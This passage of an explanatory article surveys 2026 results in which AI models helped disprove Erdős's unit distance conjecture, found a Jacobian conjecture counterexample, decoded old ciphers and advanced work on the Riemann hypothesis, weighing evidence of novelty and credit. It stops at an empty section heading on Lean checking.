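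This requires infinitely many fields whose degree grows while r stays fixed, which is hard to arrange. Golod and Shafarevich proved that a certain kind of group is infinite if it has g generators and at most g²/4 relations between them. The group here has five generators and at most six relations, one of which makes 101 split completely. Since 5²/4 = 6.25, the group is infinite, and so is the corresponding tower, which provides the required fields.

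### How much better than the grid

The model's proof didn't give a value for d, but the simplified version gives about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, tightened every step and raised d to 0.014114, though n^0.014 still grows very slowly.

| Number of points, n | n^0.014 | n^(1/3), the most the upper bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.2 | 100 |
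| 1 trillion | 1.5 | 10,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 2.2 | 100 million |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 25 | 2 × 10³³ |

The table leaves out constant factors. At a trillion points, the old grid does far better than the table's figure for the new construction. The product of the primes 5, 13, 17, 29, 37, 41 and 53 is a squared distance that occurs in 512 directions, and a grid of a million by a million has plenty of room for it. That makes more than 200 pairs per point, compared with a factor of 1.5 for the new construction. The new construction only has to beat the grid eventually, because Erdős's conjecture is about what happens as n grows without limit. The disproof matters for what it shows about geometry and has no practical use for arranging points.

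### What the model did and what people rewrote

OpenAI (2026) describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training for mathematics and no software to guide its search for a proof. The company was testing it on "a collection of Erdős problems" and doesn't say how many. It later measured how often its models solve this problem with different amounts of computing, but we can't tell from that how many other problems the model failed on.

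Alon and colleagues write that the model produced the mathematics in one shot and that people then improved the writing with Codex, another OpenAI system. Sawin writes that, at OpenAI, Lijie Chen used the model and Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the result. The outside mathematicians confirmed the proof and simplified it. The original used several primes and a more awkward type of tower. Sawin had the idea of using a single prime after reading the model's proof. Others have since translated the argument into Lean. *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents one such version, which is 14,831 lines long and takes two older theorems as given.

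OpenAI published a rewritten summary instead of the raw chain of thought. The summary provides some, though weak, evidence of how the model found the proof. Quanta Magazine reports that two experts wrote the summary with the help of Codex. Arul Shankar, one of the mathematicians in the companion paper, noticed that for most of the summary the model is trying to build a counterexample, using ideas from a wide range of fields. It drops most of these ideas quickly, then works methodically once it reaches the right one.

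Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist of computing at Leiden University, criticized the company for keeping secret the basic information needed to assess such a result, including the prompts, the training data and the computing used. The secrecy doesn't affect whether the proof is right, but it limits what readers can conclude about the model. One success in 20 attempts would suggest a more reliable model than one in 600, and a prompt that hinted at a counterexample would have given away part of the solution.

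### What mathematicians thought of it

Noga Alon, a combinatorialist at Princeton who heard Erdős speak about the problem many times, called the solution "an outstanding achievement". He thinks it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had looked for a counterexample but made no progress.

Tim Gowers, who works at Cambridge and the Collège de France, would have recommended the paper without hesitation for publication in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the leading journals. But he was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture, because he had misheard the news and spent an evening believing that the model had proved it, which he thought would have taken a major new idea. He could more easily imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting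 lucky, though he doesn't claim that the model did this.

Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. The first hint here would be to look for a counterexample, which is only a yes-or-no choice but a valuable one because nearly everyone believed the conjecture. Another hint, from Sawin, would be to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers speculates that the full list would be fairly short, and much shorter than the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof, which settled a related Erdős problem on distances. He also bets that models will soon solve many problems that people can't dismiss as easier than expected.

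Bloom was surprised too, but a little less so when he learned that the result was a counterexample, and less again when he saw that it generalized Erdős's own grid. To find it, he argues, a good mathematician would have had to:

- spend a lot of time on the problem
- try seriously to disprove something Erdős believed
- expect other number fields to be worth the effort
- know enough about towers of fields to see that existing theorems would finish the job

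Few people would meet all four conditions. Bloom gives "a moderated yes" when asked whether the proof has taught us anything about geometry. The proof shows that number theory is much more useful for such problems than people suspected, but it introduces no new geometric tools.

Melanie Matchett Wood, who also co-wrote the companion paper, believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if someone had asked them to look for one a month earlier and they had spent similar time on it. But without the model's proof, nobody had a reason to assemble them. She also warns that a published success leaves out all the times a model's claimed proof was wrong.

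Four mathematicians, including Bloom, soon built on the idea, using related techniques on Erdős's sum-product conjecture. The conjecture is about how many different sums and how many different products the pairs in a set of numbers give, where a number can be paired with itself. The set {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} has 9 sums and 14 products, while {1, 2, 4, 8, 16} has 15 sums and 9 products. The conjecture says that for large sets of n numbers, at least one of the two counts must be nearly as large as n². The four mathematicians found sets of real numbers for which both counts grow more slowly than that. The question for whole numbers is still open.

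Other work has concentrated on the remaining gap between the lower and upper bounds. The new interest in the problem led Senger (2026) to publish *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, an unfinished attempt from 2015–2021 to lower the upper bound's exponent of 4/3. The effect on other mathematicians is some evidence that the model's result was new and worth having, since they would not have needed its proof to start this work if the main idea had been common knowledge.

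### When a combination is new

All the main parts of the proof already existed. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar sorting argument on a different problem in number theory. The Golod–Shafarevich theorem is decades old, and Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers in which infinitely many primes split. Researchers in coding theory had used such towers to make high-dimensional lattices. But nobody had let the degree of the field grow without limit to place points on a plane.

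The disproof still counts as new knowledge, because it is correct and no earlier source contains it. Most human proofs also combine known tools, so a rule against combinations would exclude much of mathematics. It is harder to settle whether the model found the combination by general reasoning or by what Kambhampati calls "approximate retrieval".

Sawin gives a reason to doubt that resemblance alone was enough. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to pick another number field and take larger and larger regions of it. Sawin shows that this gives the same bound as Erdős's for every field, so nothing suggests that changing the field will help. The bound improves only if we keep the region fixed and let the field's degree grow. Tsimerman had thought of increasing the degree but found it "a very scary dynamic", with many choices about the size of the primes and the region.

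The model's detours also suggest that it didn't simply pull the relevant theorem out of its training data. It used a weaker version of the argument by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, then compensated by delicately balancing the number of primes against the size of the fields. The full published theorem would have made this unnecessary. But the model may have remembered the theorem imperfectly, and Victor Wang, who also co-wrote the companion paper, thinks the chain of thought likely shows that the model drew on Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna's work.

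Wood points out that this creates a problem of credit. If a person publishes an argument without citing similar earlier work, other mathematicians assume they didn't know of it. The model has, in some sense, seen nearly all earlier work, but its paper didn't mention several closely related ideas. This makes it hard to separate what the model worked out from what it had seen, even when the result as a whole is new.

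The model probably did some reasoning in this case, because it had to choose between many possible constructions and make the estimates fit together, which it couldn't do just by retrieving each piece. But Bloom and Tsimerman also attribute its success to patience and a very wide knowledge of technical tools. Both would help most on problems that can be solved by combining known tools in ways people haven't thought to try. The disproof is therefore much better evidence that a model can reason from existing mathematics than that it can invent the new theory some problems need.

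### Training that stops before a discovery

The strictest proposed test of novelty would restrict a model's training data. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. If it succeeded, the theory could not have come from its training data.

Such a test would be hard to run well. The text that survives from before 1911 is a small fraction of what current models are trained on, so a model might fail only because it had too little training text. A single misdated book or modern footnote could reveal the answer. The testers would also know the theory and could steer the model towards it through their choice of questions. Even a success would involve some recombination of existing ideas. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and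 the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces he later needed.

Open problems provide a milder version of the same test, because no model can have read a solution that doesn't yet exist. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tests models on 68 conjectures, and people and models had solved 17 of them by October 29, 2026. Every model tested up to then had training data that ended in June 2026 or earlier, before the first of those solutions. During the test, the models had no internet access, only an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or before. Astra's solutions therefore can't be copies of the ones that others published later.

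One of these problems could still have a forgotten earlier solution, as problem 333 did, but this is less likely because Bloom picked problems whose solutions would interest many specialists. As solutions enter the training data of later models, Epoch AI can drop the affected problems and compare models on the rest.

This approach has the opposite weakness to the 1911 test, because nobody knows in advance how large a step an open problem requires. General relativity is a known and very large step, so success in the 1911 test would be easy to recognize and hard to dismiss. The unit distance problem seemed for 80 years to need a major new idea, but a counterexample that experts could explain in a few pages resolved it.

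## Results a reader can check: the Jacobian counterexample and old ciphers

Confirming the unit distance proof took expert mathematicians, but some other results of 2026 are much easier to check. In July a mathematician used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and anyone who can multiply fractions can check most of it. In the autumn people used general-purpose models to decode old letters that nobody had been able to read. A wrong key almost never turns a long coded letter into readable text, so readable text is good evidence that the key is right.

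### What the Jacobian conjecture says

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, the map F(x, y) = (x + y², y) sends (1, 2) to (5, 2). Another polynomial map, G(u, v) = (u − v², v), reverses it.

The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks the space around a point. For two variables, we put the rates at which each output changes with each input in a square table, then subtract the product of one diagonal from the product of the other. In the example, the first output changes at rate 1 with x and 2y with y, and the second at rate 0 with x and 1 with y, so the determinant is 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1 at every point. The map (x², y) has determinant 2x, which is zero along the line x = 0. This map folds the plane along that line, so (1, 0) and (−1, 0) both land on (1,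 0).

If the determinant at a point isn't zero, the map sends any two points close enough to it to different places. The Jacobian conjecture says that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map sends every point to a different place and another polynomial map reverses it. The difficulty is that a map can keep nearby points apart and still send distant points to the same place. Similarly, two cars close together on a car park's spiral ramp are never above the same spot on the ground, but two cars a floor apart can be.

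Mathematicians usually date the Jacobian conjecture to 1939, although *Parametrized Jacobian Problem over ℂⁿ and its Complete Resolution* (2026) reports that the exact statement appeared in an 1884 paper by Ludwig Kraus. Stephen Smale later included the conjecture in his list of problems for the 21st century.

### Checking the counterexample by hand

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the counterexample on July 19, 2026, in a social media post quoted in Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. The map has three inputs and three outputs:

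- **First output:** (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- **Second output:** y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- **Third output:** 2x − 3x²y − x³z

At the point (0, 0, −1/4), every term that contains x or y vanishes, so the output is (−1/4, 0, 0).

At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The first output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The two points both map to (−1/4, 0, 0), and so does (−1, 3/2, 13/2). The map therefore has no inverse, because an inverse can return only one point for each input.

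We also need the determinant, which now comes from a three-by-three table. It is easiest to calculate where x is zero. There the third output changes only with x, at rate 2, so the determinant is 2 times a two-by-two determinant from the other outputs, 2 × (8y × 0 − 1 × 1) = −2. At other points the algebra is longer, but everything except the −2 still cancels, and a computer can confirm this almost instantly. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) checks the map with the proof assistant Isabelle. The entry is dated the day after the announcement.

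The conjecture also fails in every higher dimension, because we can add variables to the counterexample that the map leaves unchanged, as *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) explains. The two-variable case is still open.

### Why the map works

Tao found the check extremely quick but thought brute force highly unlikely to find such a map. His blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) compares the number of equations with the number of unknowns. Three polynomials of degree seven in three variables have 360 coefficients, which are the unknowns. Their Jacobian determinant can have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, and all of them must be zero, which gives 1,329 equations. A typical system with so many more equations than unknowns has no solution. This is a good argument against brute force, but a search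 that began with the right structure would have far fewer possibilities to try.

After the announcement, mathematicians worked out that such a structure exists. In Tao's version, it comes from multiplying a linear expression, such as s + 2t, by a quadratic one, such as s² + 3t², to get a cubic. If a cubic has three different linear factors, any of them can be the linear expression, and the other two multiply to give the quadratic. Three different pairs therefore have the same cubic as their product.

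But a small change to the pair always changes the product, as long as the linear part isn't also a factor of the quadratic part and we fix the scale. We have to fix the scale because doubling one part and halving the other leaves the product unchanged. Under these conditions, we can recover the pair from the product if we know roughly which factor was the linear one. So multiplication gives nearby pairs different products but gives some distant pairs the same product, which is what a counterexample has to do.

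The pair has five coefficients and the cubic has four, while the map needs three inputs and three outputs. Tao imposes one condition that keeps the two parts of the pair from sharing a factor and fixes the scale, and another that sets the cubic's s²t coefficient to 1. This leaves three free numbers on each side. Surprisingly, the pairs that meet both conditions form an exact copy of ordinary three-dimensional space, so x, y and z can label them. Tao proves this by calculation but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

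In these terms, the output (−1/4, 0, 0) stands for the cubic s²t − t³/4, which equals t(s − t/2)(s + t/2). The three points that map to this output correspond to choosing t, s − t/2 or s + t/2 as the linear part.

### What the model did and what people did

Little is publicly known about how Fable found the map. According to Ramos and colleagues, the announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work leading to the map. Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, wrote in September that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the example, beyond his use of AI. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) then shows how very elementary mathematics leads to one. A person could therefore have found a counterexample without any new theory, though van den Essen had the advantage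 of knowing that one existed.

People did much of the later work, often with AI. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) notes that Andy Jiang posted a geometric explanation within a day and that Jiang had used AI to find it. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) builds maps that send as many typical points as we like to the same point. Gao came up with the main idea, and Fable 5 helped with the proofs and the writing.

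The counterexample is almost certainly new, since an earlier one would have been famous. Two days after the announcement, Cook asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, 2026). Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample, as we would expect if its training data didn't contain one.

It is harder to tell whether the model reasoned its way to the counterexample. The unit distance proof is a long argument, so a model that wrote it must have put the steps together somehow, but a counterexample is equally correct however the model found it. Fable may have had the idea of factoring cubics, or it may have tried many structured families of maps until one worked. Tao's count makes blind luck implausible, but it can't show which of these happened.

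### Fluent but wrong: letter shifts in 2023

Like a counterexample, the key to a cipher is hard to find but easy to test. Three years earlier, a leading model couldn't reliably apply even a simple key it was given.

A letter shift replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns CAT into DBU. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) told GPT-4 the shift, gave it an example, and had it decode 100 sentences at each of the 25 possible shifts. It got 82% right for a shift of 1, 76% for a shift of 3 and about half for a shift of 13, but under 3% for every other shift.

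These results are strong evidence of pattern matching, because the procedure is the same for every shift and a model that had learned it should have done about equally well on all of them. The three shifts that worked are the ones people write about most. A shift of 1 is the usual textbook example, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 to hide text. In web text, a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common than a shift of 12.

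GPT-4's mistakes were often fluent. One message, encoded with a shift of 12, read "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet," a likely English sentence with a similar structure.

The researchers asked for the answer directly. A follow-up, *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), tested single words at all 25 shifts and found that strong models did significantly better when they wrote out their steps. By 2026 models could also write and run programs, and a program that undoes a letter shift takes only a few lines. The 2023 scores are therefore out of date, but the apocalypse sentence is still a useful warning that readable text is evidence of a correct key only if someone can apply the key mechanically and get that text.

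### A coded letter to one of Napoleon's generals

Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* reports that in September 2026 Carter Church, an AI engineer, gave GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one poor black-and-white scan of a letter written in two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. Over about six hours, the model transcribed the symbols, analyzed the cipher, wrote programs and compared the results with historical sources.

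The letter gives General Marmont, who was isolated on the Adriatic coast, the positions of the French and allied armies. It came from the headquarters of Napoleon's stepson Eugène, the viceroy of Italy. DeepTech's *尘封217年的拿破仑密信，被GPT-6 Astra用6小时解开* (2026) reports that on March 16, 1809, Napoleon had ordered Eugène to send Marmont such a message in cipher.

Church published the transcription, the key and a program that reproduces the decoding. He then consulted Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers. Tomokiyo checked the solution, marked the letter as solved and changed its date from 1807 to 1809. The match with Napoleon's order is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because the model used historical sources while working on the letter. The published program is better evidence because anyone can run it.

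The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) quotes Tomokiyo as saying that people using AI had cracked most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September. This is more informative than a single success, because he drew up the list before these models existed. But many people were trying, and nobody knows how often they failed.

### How much text a key needs

In the 1940s Claude Shannon worked out how long a coded text must be before only one key is likely to give a readable message. A letter chosen at random carries about 4.7 bits of information, while a letter of ordinary English carries only about 1.5, because the letters around it make it partly predictable. The difference is 3.2 bits, so each extra letter rules out roughly eight in nine of the remaining wrong keys. The length needed is

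letters needed ≈ log₂(number of possible keys) / 3.2.

| Type of cipher | Possible keys | Letters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Letter shift | 25 | 2 |
| Each letter has its own substitute | 4 × 10²⁶ | 28 |
| 100 symbols, each standing for any letter | 3 × 10¹⁴¹ | 147 |

A text well above this length is very unlikely to have a second readable solution. Near or below it, a solver can find a convincing message that nobody wrote. Láng's *A Typology of Pseudo-Cryptology* gives the example of a coded letter from the Zodiac Killer, a murderer who wrote to California newspapers. A historian proposed a solution for the first half that needed nearly 100 symbols for about 170 characters. By the formula, that text is barely long enough, and allowing for a few misspellings would use up the margin. Other experts rejected the solution. In 2020 David Oranchak and two colleagues solved the whole letter of 340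 characters. Others repeated their work with similar results, and the FBI confirmed the solution.

Some old letters in cipher are too short to decipher, and Tomokiyo thought this might be true of one that a French ambassador sent from Denmark in 1574. Cryptiana's *Reconstruction of a Cipher used by Charles de Danzay* (2026) describes how Sergey Ryabov read it by finding another letter from the same man with the decoded text in its margin.

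Loose keys, which let the solver give one symbol different meanings in different places, are a more serious problem. Every extra symbol then brings extra freedom, so having more text no longer helps. Láng imagines someone who claims that each group of symbols stands for a noun and that there is no grammar. That person could choose nouns that turn the same page into a prayer or a string of profanities. The "Bible Code" books have a similar flaw. They pick out evenly spaced letters that spell names and ignore the rest of the text. Critics used the same method to find assassinations in *Moby Dick*.

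### A prayer hidden in page numbers

Sir Thomas Urquhart, a 17th-century Scottish royalist, left a cipher of 64 numbers in two lines of 32. In *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, Jaff (2026) describes asking the model to choose an unsolved cipher and solve it. He told it to avoid ciphers that could have many plausible answers and ones that thousands of people had already failed to solve. He encouraged it by pointing to mathematical problems that Fable had solved.

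The model found that the cipher comes straight after 32 numbered paragraphs. For the first number in a line, it counted that many words into the first paragraph and took the first letter of the word it reached. It did the same with the second number and the second paragraph, and so on. The letters spelled out a rhyming couplet, a prayer for God to uphold King Charles the Second and make him "the supreme ruler of this land".

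The rule leaves almost no room for choice, except that one Latin phrase has to count as a single word. By Shannon's measure, a wrong rule would produce 64 readable letters about once in 10⁶¹ tries, so the model would be very unlikely to get this result by chance even if it tried billions of rules.

The same idea, with pages instead of paragraphs, also decoded most of a longer Urquhart cipher of 285 numbers. The key is looser here, with the number off by one to three words at 44 places and every page off by one from the 159th number on. Even allowing a choice of seven words at each of the 44 places adds only about 10³⁷ possible keys, while 275 readable letters rule out all but about one in 10²⁶⁵. Another check doesn't depend on the meaning of the message. At the other 231 places, the number points to the first word on the page that begins with the letter needed. A person encoding a message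 would naturally take the first suitable word, but a wrong key would produce this pattern only by chance.

Nine letters in the middle, CONERTHTO, still make no sense. The model reported them as unreadable and didn't invent a phrase, unlike GPT-4 in the apocalypse example. A reader of Bruce Schneier's security blog later checked this passage against scans of a 1652 copy in Glasgow and got the same nine letters. Oranchak wrote on the blog in November that both solutions appear to be correct, although he could trace the shorter cipher only to an 1834 edition. If a later editor added that cipher, the decoding would still be right, but Urquhart would not be its author.

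Jaff doesn't consider the solution an extraordinary feat of codebreaking. The clue was simple, and the model kept looking until it found the clue. Church likewise told AFP that AI mostly brings "persistence". He said historians had known how to attack ciphers like the 1809 letter but had more important things to do.

In another case from September, Schneier (2026), *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*, quotes an account of a user who asked the model to break any of the unbroken messages on a website about Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. The model picked one that it thought might be related to another message on the site, and guessed that it contained the place name Rosenow twice. It then wrote a simulator of the machine and a program to search for settings that fit the guess, and found the key. The method wasn't new, since wartime codebreakers also guessed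 words and searched for matching settings, and many books describe how they did it. But nobody had told the model which message to attack or which word to guess, and it had to adapt the method to a message with no published solution. That is closer to general reasoning than being able to decode only the letter shifts that are common online.

The models could test their own guesses in both mathematics and codebreaking. The historian Benjamin Breen considers this the most important condition for using them on historical problems (*AI labs need to start funding historical research*, 2026). Tomokiyo expects some of the ciphers still on his list to remain unsolved for years because too little related material exists to help a model solve them.

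## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, had become the most famous open problem in mathematics. Unlike the Jacobian counterexample, which a reader can check with fractions, the proof consisted of 17 million lines of computer code that nobody had read. Several independent programs checked it within about a day and found no errors, so the Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem.

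### What the hypothesis says about primes

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. Around a large number x, roughly one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, that is about one in 14. Adding up these chances gives an estimate, written Li(x), of the number of primes up to x. For x equal to a million, the estimate is about 78,627, which is 129 more than the true number, 78,498.

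If the Riemann hypothesis is true, this error is never much larger than √x, which is 1,000 when x is a million. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, compares the primes to numbers picked at random with these chances. A random count would typically miss the estimate by something like √x, just as a long run of coin tosses seldom gives exactly half heads.

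Riemann's own version is about the zeta function, which adds up 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ and so on. At s = 2 the total is about 1.645. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) explains how this sum contains information about primes. Every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, so we can rewrite the sum as a product with one factor for each prime.

Riemann extended the function to complex numbers a + bi, where a is the real part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points with real parts between 0 and 1. Each of these other zeros adds a wave to the error in the prime count. If the zero has real part β, the wave grows roughly like x to the power β. The hypothesis is that β is always 1/2, so all these zeros lie on one vertical line, called the critical line. The zeros are symmetrical about this line, so any zero to its left would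 have a matching zero to its right, which would make the error larger.

### From 41.6% to 67.2% of the zeros

Mathematicians had spent a century on the easier question of what share of the zeros they could prove to be on the line. Hardy proved in 1914 that infinitely many zeros are on the line, Levinson in 1974 that more than a third are, and Conrey in 1989 that more than two fifths are (Lamzouri, 2026, *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*). The figure had risen only to 41.6% when Anthropic reported in August 2026 that an unreleased version of Claude had raised it to 67.2%.

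Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked the model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. The model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 subagents, which are copies of the model working on parts of the problem. They wrote hundreds of programs, checked their ideas against known zeros and reviewed one another's work. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens. Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going", which seems to have helped the model get past its initial doubt that it could make progress.

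Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* follows one subagent through three and a half hours of this search. Another copy of Claude had told it to develop a way of limiting the zeros off the line. It found that the approach didn't work, then used the same mathematical object in a way its instructions hadn't suggested. This looks more like reasoning than following a familiar procedure. However, the transcript omits the model's thinking text, so readers can see what it tried but not all of the reasoning behind it.

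The method goes back to Hugh Montgomery, who in 1973 assumed the hypothesis and asked how many zeros are simple, meaning that no other zero is in the same place. Suppose there are five zeros and two of them coincide. If we count the ordered pairs of zeros that share a place, including each zero paired with itself, the three simple zeros give three pairs and the other two give four, for a total of seven. Twice the number of zeros minus the number of pairs is 10 − 7 = 3, which is the number of simple zeros. If three or more zeros share a place, the subtraction gives too low a number, but it never gives too high a one.

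Montgomery couldn't count coinciding pairs directly, so he bounded their number with a smoothed count of nearby pairs, which he could calculate from the primes. This came to about 4/3 pairs per zero, so at least 2 − 4/3 = 2/3 of the zeros are simple. A refinement raises this to 67.25%. But the argument required that no pair contribute a negative amount to the smoothed count, and Montgomery could guarantee this only if all the zeros were on the line.

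Claude removed the assumption by putting the zeros on and off the line into one large matrix and treating their positive and negative contributions together. The same subtraction gives a minimum for the zeros that are both simple and on the line. Claude relied heavily on recent work by mathematicians who had partly removed Montgomery's assumption, and on a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. Its subagents downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had already published the result.

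James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the problem needed "a new real idea" and that Claude seemed to have provided one. But he saw no way to get from these methods to a proof of the hypothesis. Even a proof for 100% of the zeros would not have been enough, because infinitely many exceptions can still make up 0% of an infinite list, just as the square numbers make up 0% of the whole numbers.

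Lamzouri called Claude's argument "technically intricate" and its main mechanism "not immediately transparent". By September 9 he had replaced the matrix with a single inequality and obtained two more results, one of which is that at least 88.76% of the zeros are simple, on the line, or both.

### A band around the line

The August result allowed zeros with real parts as close to 1 as you like. On October 6, OpenAI released a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8, so every zero is within 3/8 of the critical line. The statement that there is any such fixed limit below 1 is called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

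Cook (2026), in *Consequences of progress toward the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains how the new result affects estimates of the number of primes up to x. The new bound on the error grows like x^(7/8), apart from a logarithmic factor, while the full hypothesis gives x^(1/2). The best earlier bound grows faster than x raised to any fixed power below 1.

| Numbers up to x | Number of primes | x^(1/2) | x^(7/8) |
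|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 3.8 × 10¹⁰ | 10⁶ | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²² | 10¹² | 10²¹ |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 4.4 × 10⁹⁷ | 10⁵⁰ | 3.2 × 10⁸⁷ |

The table ignores constants and logarithms. The 7/8 limit is useless at a trillion, where it is almost as large as the number of primes, but it becomes very good for huge numbers. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that most consequences of the full hypothesis follow from the weaker one.

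OpenAI's proof uses the Möbius function, μ(n). It is 0 if the square of a prime divides n. Otherwise it is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, so μ(12) = 0, μ(6) = 1 and μ(30) = −1. If the +1s and −1s cancel well enough, the zeta function can't have zeros far to the right of the line. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) describes how the model moved the problem to a number system containing √−3. There it could absorb the Möbius values into quantities called cubic Gauss sums, which are the coefficients of a highly symmetric function. It then used this symmetry to control the sums.

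Nearly all these tools were known, and some came from work by Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology. Dunn called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". *What the Machine Invented* reports that an initial search found no earlier use of this symmetry to control Möbius sums. Like the unit distance disproof, the proof was new mainly in how it combined known ideas. *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)* (Ji, 2026) is a later version that is shorter and more readable, but it only rules out zeros with real parts above 599/600.

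### What Alpöge and Claude each did

By Alpöge's account, he chose the direction and Claude took the lead near the end. In early October he began working from an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 had found an elementary proof of special cases of a related hypothesis for equations in finite number systems. Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for ordinary primes, where Claude began making suggestions that amazed him. He writes that this happened dozens of times, and that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics involved.

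He also credits a less noticed argument from OpenAI, about possible zeros very close to 1, which he recognized as a version of Stepanov's method with one important ingredient missing. He writes that he realized only later that he could prove the hypothesis itself, when he had his own proof of related theorems by André Weil and Pierre Deligne. He thanks Radziwiłł, Peter Sarnak and Manjul Bhargava, among others.

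This account comes from one participant, who works for the company that makes the model. He took part of the timeline from a summary by Claude and warns that he is paraphrasing parts he doesn't know well. The split between his ideas and the model's is therefore much less certain than the proof. If he is roughly right, the proof is stronger evidence of what a model can do when an expert chooses the direction than of what it can do alone.

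### The idea of the argument

Stepanov wanted to prove an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation. He built a polynomial that is zero several times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,100 has at most 1,100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times over at each solution, there can be at most 110 solutions. The number of times a zero repeats is called its multiplicity, which was missing from OpenAI's argument.

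We can find the multiplicity of a polynomial's zero by taking derivatives. For example, x² has a double zero at 0 because its derivative, 2x, is zero there too. But whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so Stepanov's method doesn't apply directly to ordinary primes.

Alpöge and Claude used theta lifts instead. A theta function is an infinite sum with many hidden symmetries, such as 1 + 2q + 2q⁴ + 2q⁹ + …, in which the powers are square numbers. A theta lift uses a theta function to turn one highly symmetrical function into another with different symmetries. In the proof, each lift takes the place of one more repeat of a zero. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of about √X lifts, or about a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge picked this as the step that would most astonish other mathematicians.

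Each prime power n up to X (2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 and so on) adds (X/n − 1) times the natural logarithm of the prime that n is a power of. For X = 10 the total is about 9.11, while a smooth estimate, X ln X − 1.577X, gives 7.25. A zero off the critical line would make the difference between the total and the estimate swing more and more widely in both directions. A proof therefore only has to limit the difference in one direction, which makes the problem easier.

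Finding that limit is the hard part. Liu (2026) sets out the argument in six parts in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Liu builds a family of symmetrical functions, uses theta lifts to show that a certain lattice can't be too large, and uses other number theory to show that a related determinant can't be too small. The last part turns these estimates into a statement about primes. The argument also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe, for example, how many primes end in 3.

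Claude had looked at something similar in August. Anthropic's list of abandoned approaches includes a "theta tower", marked "no escape". Claude was looking for a different property then, so the idea it abandoned may not have been the same one. But it gave up on a related approach when working mostly unguided, which suggests that Alpöge's choice of setting mattered.

### What Lean checked

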